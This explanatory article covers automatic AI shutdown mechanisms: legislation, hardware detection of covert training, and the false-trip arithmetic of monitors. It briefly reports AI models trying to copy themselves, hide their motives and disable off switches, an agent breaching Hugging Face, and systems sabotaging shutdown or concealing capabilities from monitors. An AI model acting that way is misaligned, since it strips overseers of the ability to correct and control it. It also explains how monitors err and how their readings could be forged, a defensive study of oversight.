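# Fail-closed automatic halts in AI systems and the cost of false trips

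## What is a fail-closed automatic halt, and why take people and software out of it?

A fail-closed automatic halt is a protective mechanism that stops a system, or part of it, without waiting for anyone to decide. It acts when a measured quantity reaches a set value or when permission to run lapses. "Fail-closed" means that a fault in the mechanism, a power cut or a missing permission also stops the system. Chemical plants, railways and nuclear reactors have used such halts for generations, and stock exchanges suspend trading automatically when prices move too far. In the 2020s, companies began to put automatic stops on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), and policy researchers have proposed halts inside the chips that AI runs on. No such chip halt has a public operating record, so anyone assessing one has to rely on evidence from other industries and on design estimates.

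When an automatic halt fires, engineers call it a trip. A halt that needs no one's consent will sometimes trip when there is no danger. Whether it is worth installing depends largely on how often that happens and how much is lost each time.

### A pressure trip, part by part

Suppose a pump feeds liquid into a steel vessel in a chemical plant. The vessel normally runs at 10 bar, and its makers rated it for 16. The plant's engineers fit a pressure trip that cuts off the feed at 13 bar, which is called the trip point.

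The mechanism has three parts. The sensor is a pressure switch, a diaphragm that bends as the pressure rises and pushes two electrical contacts apart at 13 bar. The logic is a relay, a switch that an electromagnet holds closed for as long as current flows through its coil. The final element, the engineers' term for the part that does the stopping, is a valve in the feed pipe. Compressed air holds this valve open against a spring that would otherwise shut it, and a small electric pilot valve lets the air in.

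At 13 bar the contacts open and cut the current to the relay's coil. The relay then opens and cuts the current to the pilot valve, which lets the air escape. The spring then closes the feed valve, and the feed stops. Each step happens because current or air pressure is lost, so the shutdown needs no power. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. Its advantage is that a cut wire, a dead power supply or a burst air line also closes the valve.

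The opposite arrangement, energise-to-trip, needs current to trigger the stop. Designers choose it where the protective action is itself harmful, such as flooding a room with fire-suppressing gas, so that a blown fuse doesn't set it off. But a broken wire disables the protection without any outward sign, so someone has to keep checking the wire.

De-energising does not protect against every fault. Sludge can block the short pipe between the vessel and the sensor. The contacts can weld together or the feed valve can seize open, and then the pump keeps feeding at 14 bar and above. A design is fail-closed only for the faults that its designers foresaw and managed to make safe.

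After a trip, the pressure falls back below 13 bar. If the contacts then closed and the valve reopened, the plant would cycle between running and tripping while the original cause remained. Designers therefore add a latch. The relay's coil draws its current through one of the relay's own contacts, so once the relay has dropped out, it cannot pull itself back in. Although the stop is automatic, restarting requires a person to press a reset button, which works only once the pressure is back below the trip point.

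A machine can be built to run until it receives a stop signal, or to run only while it keeps receiving permission. Someone who wants to keep the first kind running only has to block the stop signal. Blocking the signal to the second kind stops it, so they would have to forge the permission instead. A deadman's switch on a train works the second way, because the brakes come on when the driver's foot lifts off a pedal. So would the expiring licences for AI chips that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes these as an operating licence without which a chip would not run. The drawback of this design is that a lost connection or a clerical delay stops the machine just as a deliberate refusal would.

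### Which way a failure falls

A protective design is fail-closed if its own failure stops the hazardous process, whatever the individual valves and switches do. The word "closed" can mislead. The feed valve on the vessel closes when power fails, but a valve on a cooling line should open, for the same reason. Electricians, meanwhile, call a circuit closed when current flows through it.

In a fail-open design, the system keeps running when its protective mechanism fails. Much ordinary software works this way. If a content filter crashes or responds too slowly, a website's operator may let requests through unfiltered so that customers notice nothing. That can be a reasonable business decision, but it removes the protection when something has already gone wrong.

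Some systems have no safe way to stop. An aircraft in mid-flight is the standard example. Its designers duplicate computers, sensors and power supplies so that it keeps working after a fault, which is called fail-operational behaviour. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses fly-by-wire flight control as its example of a system that would need the strictest of four safety integrity levels, which grade how dependable a safety function has to be. It also lists emergency shutdown systems in nuclear plants and lockout systems in factories among common safety-critical systems. Stopping is one safety strategy among several, and it assumes that the system is safer stopped than running.

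At any given moment danger is either present or absent, and the halt either fires or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Danger present | No danger present |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt fires** | Correct trip | False trip |
| **Halt does not fire** | Missed demand | Correct running |

Engineers call a real danger on which the mechanism ought to act a "demand", and they also call a false trip a "spurious trip". If a broken wire closes the feed valve while the vessel is at 10 bar, that is a false trip, even though the mechanism responded as its designers intended. Fail-closed design accepts more false trips in return for fewer missed demands.

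People who work with an automatic halt can see its false trips much more easily than they can tell whether it protects them. A false trip is obvious at once because production stops and someone has to explain why. A seized safety valve can go unnoticed for years, until the pressure rises. Even after a correct trip, people can doubt that it was needed, because the vessel did not burst and nobody can rerun the day without the halt.

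### From interlocks to tripwires

These mechanisms developed from the industrial interlock, a device that prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. By the mid-nineteenth century, railways used mechanical interlocks to keep signalmen from clearing two trains onto conflicting routes. George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, from the 1870s, added the fail-closed principle. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if the train breaks in two, the pressure drops and both halves stop.

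The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, had both a manual and an automatic emergency stop. A physicist stood by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod into the pile. A separate safety rod would release by itself if the measured radiation passed a set level. This rod released late that morning, when the reactor was in no danger, because the team had set the level too low. Fermi sent everyone to lunch, and the reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction that afternoon.

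The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling such mechanisms "tripwires". A tripwire runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly in secret from it, and shuts the system down if the tests find signs of dangerous activity, such as an attempt to escape confinement or a sudden jump in ability. Bostrom classed tripwires as a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do rather than shaping its goals. He regarded capability control as a temporary and auxiliary measure at best.

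Bostrom's proposal has the same parts as the pressure trip (a sensor, a rule and a stop), but its sensor tests an AI's behaviour or abilities. Pressure is a physical quantity, and engineers know at what pressure steel gives way. A diagnostic test of an AI nearly always needs software to run it, and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as dangerous activity. A tripwire can therefore work without a human operator but still depend heavily on human judgement.

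### Four degrees of mediation

Halts differ in how much judgement is required between the sign of danger and the stop. In the least automatic kind, a person presses stop, as with Agent Kill Switch, a current product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. According to Axios, it then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working.

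In a second arrangement, software alerts a person, and the stop follows unless that person clears the alarm. An example is OpenAI's rule that responders pause an agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The person now has to find a reason to let the system continue, rather than a reason to stop it, as in the first arrangement.

Software can also stop the system with no person involved. OpenAI's stated goal for severe cases is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures". The system then stops as soon as the monitoring software reaches a verdict, but the decision to stop is correct only if that verdict is.

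In the most extreme case, a circuit stops the system, as in the pressure trip. No software interprets the reading, and no one can change the rule from a keyboard.

Most of what people now call an AI kill switch relies on an operator, an official or monitoring software. The chip licences come closest to a circuit, but a person or program would still have to decide whether to renew the permission. One reason for this reliance is that a powerful AI system has no final element equivalent to the valve on the vessel's only feed pipe. It runs across many computers, and as Axios points out, there is no single plug to pull. A designer has to choose among cutting power, network access, credentials and computing capacity, and each choice leaves something else running.

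### Stops that a person orders

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have concentrated on stops that a person triggers. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers stopping under human oversight. *Article 14* (the European Commission's online edition, as amended to 27 July 2026) requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that they halt in a safe state.

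"Safe state" is a plant engineering term, but the rest of Article 14 relies on people. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and spot anomalies, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Article 14 allows safeguards built into the system, so a provider could add an automatic halt but is not required to. These obligations have not yet taken effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in an annex, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside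 products that other EU safety law already regulates.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and, with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

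The bill specifies the equivalent of the pressure trip's valve, but it has officials do the job of the sensor and the logic. A company has 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines whether such an incident has occurred, and may then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, and an order issued after such an incident would be too late to prevent that harm. Other covered incidents could come earlier, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or concealing a capability from a monitor, so an order might sometimes arrive before serious harm, though it would still have to wait for a report and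 a decision.

The appeals procedure resembles a latch, because an order to stop stays in force if the Secretary does nothing. A company may petition against an order within 48 hours, but the order stands in the meantime, and the petition counts as refused if the Secretary has not ruled within five days. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The bill may not have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties.

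In late November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for its passage before the end of the Congress. Louisiana Republican John Kennedy had already asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a separate bill, his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection defeats such a request, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

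In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter of the House bill urged Congress to ensure that "humans remain the ones who can say stop". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The builders of a pressure trip have to settle these questions before the plant starts up.

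### Why leave the stop to a circuit?

Speed is the most obvious reason to take people out of the halt. A relay drops out within a few hundredths of a second and a valve can close within seconds, while a person has to notice an alarm, understand it and act. How much this matters depends on how fast the danger develops. According to OpenAI, as reported by Axios, the company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, a person with half an hour to decide would have been fast enough, and the argument from speed depends on faster incidents.

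Human weakness is a reason to take people out of the halt even when an incident unfolds slowly. The National Academies observe that human controllers in general may lose track of the situation, miss the signs of an approaching threat or take the wrong action. A circuit also removes the hesitation of an operator who does see the warning. Such an operator may delay because stopping brings certain and immediate losses, while the danger may turn out to be nothing, and whoever pressed the button will be blamed for a needless stop.

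A circuit that shares nothing with the software it stops is also harder for that software to subvert. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable the off switch.

An automatic halt also commits people to a decision they made in advance, when they were calm. A person with a stop button can be talked out of using it by a manager with a deadline, a customer, or conceivably the AI system itself. Lieu makes a related point in defence of his bill. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led to two of Anthropic's most powerful models going offline. In his view, Washington was improvising with a tool never meant for the purpose: "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." However, people can still be pressured over where to set the trip point beforehand and when to reset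 the system afterwards, even if they cannot interfere during the halt itself.

By contrast, Lieu's other complaint about the June episode is that the government had no graduated options between doing nothing and a shutdown that people felt around the world. His bill would have the Secretary consider slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These judgments require knowledge of the circumstances, which a circuit lacks. At 13 bar the feed valve closes whether a reaction is running out of control or the operators are carrying out a planned pressure test. Engineers can add stages, such as an alarm at 12 bar and a trip at 13, but each stage still responds only to the pressure reading.

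This blindness is tolerable in a pressure vessel because pressure is what bursts the steel. An AI system has no equivalent measurement. Its power draw and the traffic on its network cables are easy enough to measure, but a surge in either could come from an agent copying itself or from ordinary heavy use.

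## What can a halt without software detect in an AI system?

AI systems that control machinery have physical quantities that directly affect the danger, as the vessel's pressure does. A robot arm injures people by hitting or crushing them, so its speed, force and distance from the nearest person matter whatever software steers it. A circuit can stop the arm based on any of these without interpreting what the robot is doing. For AI systems that only compute, nearly everything a circuit can measure is a proxy, a quantity that only sometimes accompanies the danger.

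### Robots: the signal is the danger

Factories set physical limits on robots long before robots ran on AI. One such limit is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening of a robot's cell. When someone breaks a beam, a relay cuts the power to the arm's motors and the brakes come on. The designer decides where to put the curtain based on how long the arm takes to stop. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so if the sensor, relay and brakes together need half a second, someone could cover 0.8 metres before the arm is still. The curtain has to stand at least that far from the arm's reach, plus an allowance for a hand pushed through the beams.

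A halt can detect speed and force in a similar way. International standards limit a robot arm to 250 millimetres per second while a person is inside the cell programming it by hand. Robots that share a workspace with people stop when they press too hard on something, and the permitted force is lower for a face than for a thigh.

These halts still produce false trips, because a dropped box breaks a beam just as a leg does. They also miss any harm that isn't a collision. For example, a pharmacy robot can gently place the wrong drug in a tray without exceeding any limit.

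### What a circuit can read in a data centre

Temperature inside a computer directly indicates one danger, heat damage. Processors shut themselves down when the silicon gets too hot, even if the operating system has crashed. Temperature is only a proxy for what an AI model is doing, and it shows the same activity as power draw, but more slowly. The other signals are also proxies, and each can have harmless causes.

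| Signal | Danger it could stand for | Harmless cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| High power draw | An unauthorised training run | A busy day for a permitted service |
| High temperature | The same, some minutes later | A failed fan |
| Heavy outgoing network traffic | Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up | A nightly backup |
| High count of operations | A training run above a legal limit | A long scientific simulation |
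| Missing heartbeat | A control program that has crashed or lost contact | A loose cable |
| Broken enclosure | An attempt to disable the protection | A repair |

A deadman's switch for software relies on a heartbeat, a signal that the program must send at regular intervals. The switch detects a frozen program, but a program that is doing harm can keep sending its heartbeat on time. Harmless events can also trigger enclosure sensors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees for AI chips, include a low rate of false positives among their design goals for both tamper sensing and the processor that would check a chip's work.

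Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An electricity meter can give only a rough count of operations, because the energy each one uses varies with the precision of the arithmetic and the numbers involved. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this energy in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using an Nvidia A100, a type of processor (GPU) that runs AI systems. It ranged from 0.786 picojoules per operation, for low-precision arithmetic on zeros, to 19.5 for high-precision arithmetic on nonzero numbers. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

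Knowing the numerical precision of the declared work narrows the range, but not enough. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that even with this knowledge, a meter alone could fail to rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed one because undeclared work might use a faster number format. Under their tightest restrictions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the figure falls to 0.059. A counter on the chip would make the estimate unnecessary, but it would count permitted operations along with forbidden ones.

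### A power threshold for an unauthorised training run

Suppose an agreement lets a data hall run finished AI models (inference) but not train new ones. The hall has 16 servers with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each. An engineer wires a relay to cut the power when the servers' processors together draw 40 kilowatts.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power measurements from equipment of this kind at a US national laboratory. While 16 such servers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion, their processors drew between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The relay would therefore trip at one of the peaks, as the engineer intended.

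The halt would also trip on work that the agreement allows. A standard speed test, which solves large systems of equations, pushed each GPU to 696 watts, just under its 700-watt rating. Across 64 GPUs that comes to 44.5 kilowatts, before counting the servers' other processors. Vercellino and colleagues expect batch inference, in which a model works through a stack of requests at once, to run close to the rating too. A company could therefore lose power while its model summarised a backlog of documents overnight.

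Moving the trip point wouldn't separate training from inference, because the two overlap in power draw. At 50 kilowatts, the relay wouldn't trip on the speed test, but it wouldn't trip on the training run either. At 20 kilowatts, it would catch smaller training runs but also trip on a good deal of ordinary inference.

The same problem arises with a subtler measure, the number of calculations a GPU performs for each byte it fetches from memory. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them fell inside the range typical of training.

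### Recognising work by its pattern

Researchers have had more success with patterns over time. In a training run, the GPUs calculate at high power, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second in a large cluster. Each GPU also updates the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 17 language models, in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work such as sorting numbers. The researchers built a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to classify the traces as training, inference or other work. It classified 97% of them correctly, even for models left out of its training data. The weight update was the clearest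 sign of training, as its signal is quieter than that of the calculations around it. The inference traces covered only the phase in which a model reads its prompt, not the phase in which it writes an answer.

Rahman and Tajdari built a detector for training runs from readings that GPUs report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it was 98.2% accurate, with a false positive rate of 3.06%. It struggled with unfamiliar hardware only when it had been built from a narrow range of GPUs. A version built from eight GPU models scored at least 99.4% on the ninth, while one built from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs. Unfamiliar workloads were harder, and the detector caught only between 43% and 87% of the most difficult kinds of disguised training when its data had included no examples of them.

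A separate test suggests that an inspector cannot predict from a detector's design what errors it will make on new recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new traces from an H200. One mistook a permitted model reading prompts for training in every trace. The other did so in only 2.4% of traces, but it completely missed a training run that shared the GPU with permitted work.

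Kimpson's own detector is trained only on permitted work and flags everything else. Given recordings of all the permitted work, it flagged at least 99.9% of training and only 0.6% of the permitted text generation. These figures come from one small model on one GPU and depend heavily on the recordings. When the recordings left out prompt-reading, the detector flagged all prompt-reading. A version built from about four minutes of text generation on a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. In a commercial data centre, permitted work changes whenever a customer arrives or a company updates its model, so a halt wired to this detector would keep tripping until someone recorded the new work.

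The detector could also fail silently. In one faulty set-up, the recordings used to set its trip point included idle time, but those used to teach it did not. The detector then missed all 188 bouts of training hidden among permitted work, and raised no alarm on the permitted work either.

An inspector may not get close enough to clamp a probe on every GPU, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm at a building's electricity meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They used simulated data because operators don't share real measurements. With the trip point set to flag 1% of ordinary inference traces, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs.

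Kimpson and colleagues then tested five loads that have a rhythm similar to training but don't train a model, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a power controller cycling up and down. Three classifiers, each set to the same 1% false positive rate, classified each load as training in at least 97% of traces. The low false positive rate held only for the kind of inference used to set it. The researchers point out that a better classifier would not solve this, because any detector must treat two identical power traces alike. They add that real inference can also be rhythmic, such as when a company evaluates a model in bulk.

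Network traffic offers another pattern, since GPUs that work on the same job exchange data. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, used records from network switches to identify which GPUs belonged to which training job, and report 100% accuracy from one minute of traffic. But the platform they studied exists to host training, so their system had to separate one training job from another, which is easier than telling training from everything else a data centre does.

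### When the danger lies in the meaning

Training has a recognisable physical rhythm, but misuse of a finished model may not. A model does much the same arithmetic when it writes a program to encrypt a company's backups as when it writes ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files. The power draw can be the same in both cases, even though they differ in who will run the program and on whose files.

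Content does leave some physical trace. Kimpson and colleagues found that changing only the numbers an A100 GPU multiplied altered the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.9. That difference depends on how many transistors switch, which has no known connection with whether a text is harmful. Gargiulo and Kulp mention attacks that have reconstructed users' text from the side effects of some models' computation, but someone or something would still have to read and judge that text, which a relay cannot do.

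Software or a person has to detect dangers of this kind, and the hardware can only carry out the stop. In a fail-closed version, the detector keeps a relay energised for as long as it finds nothing wrong. If the detector flags 3% of harmless cases, the halt trips on those 3%, however well made the relay is. If the detector misses a real danger, the relay stays closed and the system keeps running. The same is true of classifiers applied to a model's text. The system also stops if the detector crashes, which adds false trips that the detector's published error rate doesn't include.

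Splitting the work this way also weakens one of the main arguments for a circuit, that it shares nothing with the software it stops. The GPU readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study pass through software on the monitored machine, so whoever controls that machine could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that a working system would need tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings. A clamp-on probe avoids the problem if the detector runs on a separate computer.

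### Permission that expires

The expiring licences proposed for AI chips do not rely on detection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach offline licensing. A licensed chip has to measure how much of its licence is left and check that the licence is genuine, but it doesn't have to classify its workloads, so it can't misclassify unfamiliar ones.

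For the same reason, a halt without software cannot distinguish good use from bad. A lapsed licence stops a hospital's diagnostic model as well as an illegal training run, and a valid licence lets both continue. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many AI chips can connect to one another. This would prevent the largest training runs without having to identify them, but it would still allow smaller training jobs and inference, including harmful uses.

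Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only when auditors have evidence that the chips' recent use followed the rules. This reintroduces detection, but the auditors can take their time, whereas a detector wired to a relay has to respond at once. However, a harmful job started just after a renewal can run until the licence expires.

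## Where should the trip point be set, and how many trips will be false?

Most detectors give a score, so an engineer has to choose the score at which the halt fires. A lower trip point catches more dangers but causes more false trips. The right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common the danger is.

### Comparing the cost of two mistakes

Suppose an automatic halt monitors AI agents' tasks. Let p be the probability that a task is dangerous, given everything the detector has measured. Let C be the cost of a false stop and L the loss that a correct stop prevents.

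If the halt fires, it does so wrongly with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)C. If it doesn't fire, the expected cost is pL. Stopping is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

With C at $10,000 and L at $10 million, the halt should fire once the probability of danger passes about 0.1%. With L at $500,000, the threshold rises to about 2%, so the halt should still fire on some tasks that are very probably harmless.

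Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general form of this rule and applies it to credit card purchases. In his example, a bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% when it approves an honest one. Refusing a fraud is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest customer costs it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above 4%. Likewise, an agent that can move money should have a lower trip point than one that can only draft letters.

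Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he found in the cost table published with a set of German bank-loan data. With a halt, the easy mistake is to forget that a correct stop also interrupts work, so L has to be the loss prevented minus the cost of the stop. If an agent is about to do $20,000 of damage and any stop costs $10,000, a correct stop saves only $10,000. The threshold is then 50%, not the 33% that comes from using the full damage as L.

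When L is small, false stops can do more harm than correct stops do good, even if failures are common. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots controlled by AI models, where a correct stop saves only the time the robot would have spent on a failing attempt. One robot failed in 14% of attempts, and its monitor caught 88% of those failures. Stopping would have been worthwhile only if the monitor had flagged at most 1.01% of successful attempts, but it flagged 7.25%. For a second robot, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

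### Why rare dangers make most trips false

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which are dangerous. If the detector catches 90% of dangerous tasks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the halt will trip on nine of the dangerous tasks and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Only nine of about 1,009 trips, or 0.9%, will be correct.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. If b is the base rate (the share of tasks that are dangerous), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

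P(danger, given a trip) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

A flag from this detector multiplies the odds of danger by d/f, which is 900. That is strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 99,999, so danger remains unlikely.

People who overlook the base rate expect most alarms from a good detector to be real, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real.

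Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real, because a security officer would soon ignore a less reliable system. An automatic halt doesn't depend on a person's continued attention, so it can be worthwhile with a far lower share of correct trips. In the example, 0.9% of trips are correct, which is above the 0.1% threshold when L is $10 million. The nine correct trips save $90 million, and the false ones cost $10 million. If L is $500,000, the correct trips save only $4.5 million, and the company would be better off without the halt. The break-even value of L is about $1.1 million.

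Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits an intrusion detection system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. This holds for the share of alarms that are real, but not always for the total cost. If L is $10 million, catching the tenth dangerous task would save as much as eliminating all 1,000 false trips.

The 90% and 0.1% in this example are generous. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measured how well monitors catch misbehaviour by language models in unfamiliar situations. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the best combination caught 36% of cases. If the halt in the example performed like that, it would make 3.6 correct trips and 5,000 false ones per million tasks. It would lose money even with L at $10 million, because the false trips would cost $50 million and the correct ones would save $36 million.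 At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detection rate was 44.8%. Loosening the trip point to that level would add another 5,000 false trips per million tasks and catch, on average, less than one more dangerous task.

If an alarm's error rates stay the same, a smaller share of its warnings will be right when violations are rarer. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), 98% of one alarm's warnings were right where 503 of the 4,200 decisions it monitored were violations. With the same error rates and only one violation per 100,000 decisions, about 0.4% of its warnings would be right.

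A detector's own probability estimates need the same correction, for which Elkan gives a formula. Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples, because real dangers are scarce. If such a detector puts the probability of danger at 99%, the corrected probability at a base rate of one in 100,000 is about 0.099%. That is just below the threshold for an L of $10 million, but an engineer who used the uncorrected 99% would stop the task.

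### Requiring two detectors to agree

A designer can reduce false trips by adding a second detector and halting only when both flag a task. Industrial plants do the same with their sensors, using voting rules when there are more than two.

If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, the probability that both flag a given harmless task is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. False trips fall from 1,000 to about one. Detection also falls, from 90% to 81%, because the halt doesn't fire if either detector misses.

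Independence is a strong assumption, since an unusual but harmless task may well confuse both detectors. If both raise even a tenth of their false alarms on the same tasks, about 100 false trips remain.

| Per million tasks | Correct trips | False trips | Net gain if L is $10 million | Net gain if L is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 1,000 | $80 million | −$5.5 million |
| Two, independent errors | 8.1 | 1 | $81 million | $4.0 million |
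| Two, a tenth of false alarms shared | 8.1 | 100 | $80 million | $3.1 million |

With L at $500,000, requiring a second detector to agree turns a loss into a gain. With L at $10 million, it makes almost no difference, because the money saved on false trips roughly equals the extra losses from missed dangers. With L at $100 million, it would leave the company about $80 million worse off. The company would do better to let either detector trigger the halt, which raises detection to 99% and doubles the false trips to about 2,000.

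AI models used as detectors may share far more than a tenth of their errors. Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. If the false alarms of the two detectors in the example had that correlation, about 390 false trips would remain. This estimate is rough because Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, and the detectors in the example err far less often.

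Choosing more accurate models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A designer can instead combine different kinds of evidence, such as the text an agent writes and the activity inside the model.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested such a pairing on agents that might give in to an attempt to make them leak information. It paired a probe of the model's internal activity with a text-based check. With the trip points set so that at most one harmless episode in twenty was halted, the text check alone missed most leaks, including some that the probe caught. Requiring both to agree therefore missed leaks that the probe would have caught, because a pair that must agree can't catch more than its weaker member.

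### Waiting for more evidence

The further evidence can come from watching for longer instead of from a second detector. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds. They should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and test further in between. A halt could work similarly by letting a mildly suspicious task continue while the detector takes more readings.

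Repeating a check makes false trips more likely. If each check has a 0.1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, checking each task 1,000 times will stop 63% of harmless tasks. For this reason, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the chance that a monitor flags a safe text at one or more steps.

Requiring stronger evidence before each check trips reduces false trips, but it also makes the checks miss more real dangers. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested software that looks for changes in the data reaching an AI model. One common measure raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when daily batches held fewer than 200 samples. A standard correction for repeated testing reduced false alarms in the statistical detectors but made them less sensitive.

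The statistician Abraham Wald took a different approach in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His test adds up the evidence from successive readings and stops as soon as the total is strong enough. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald explains that the investigator chooses in advance how much risk of each wrong decision to accept.

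Suppose a detector's reading is high 10% of the time in a harmless task and 50% of the time in a dangerous one. A high reading is five times as likely in a dangerous task, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 5. A low reading multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the base rate is one in 100,000 and L is $10 million, the readings must raise the odds about 100-fold before stopping has a lower expected cost than continuing, which takes three high readings in a row. If L is $500,000, they must raise the odds about 2,000-fold, which takes five.

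In practice, even a dangerous task produces some low readings among the high ones. On average, the total takes at least nine readings to reach 100 and at least fourteen to reach 2,000. If an agent can finish copying a secret file within ten readings, a halt set at 2,000 will usually fire too late. A late halt also prevents less of the loss, so waiting reduces L.

Wald's test assumes that a task is either harmless or dangerous from the start. But an agent may work normally for hours and then go wrong, and the thousands of low readings from the normal period would outweigh the high ones that follow. E. S. Page's 1954 cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM) keeps a running total of the logarithm of each multiplier, which is +1.61 for a high reading in the example and −0.59 for a low one. It never lets the total fall below zero, so a long normal period can't cancel out later high readings.

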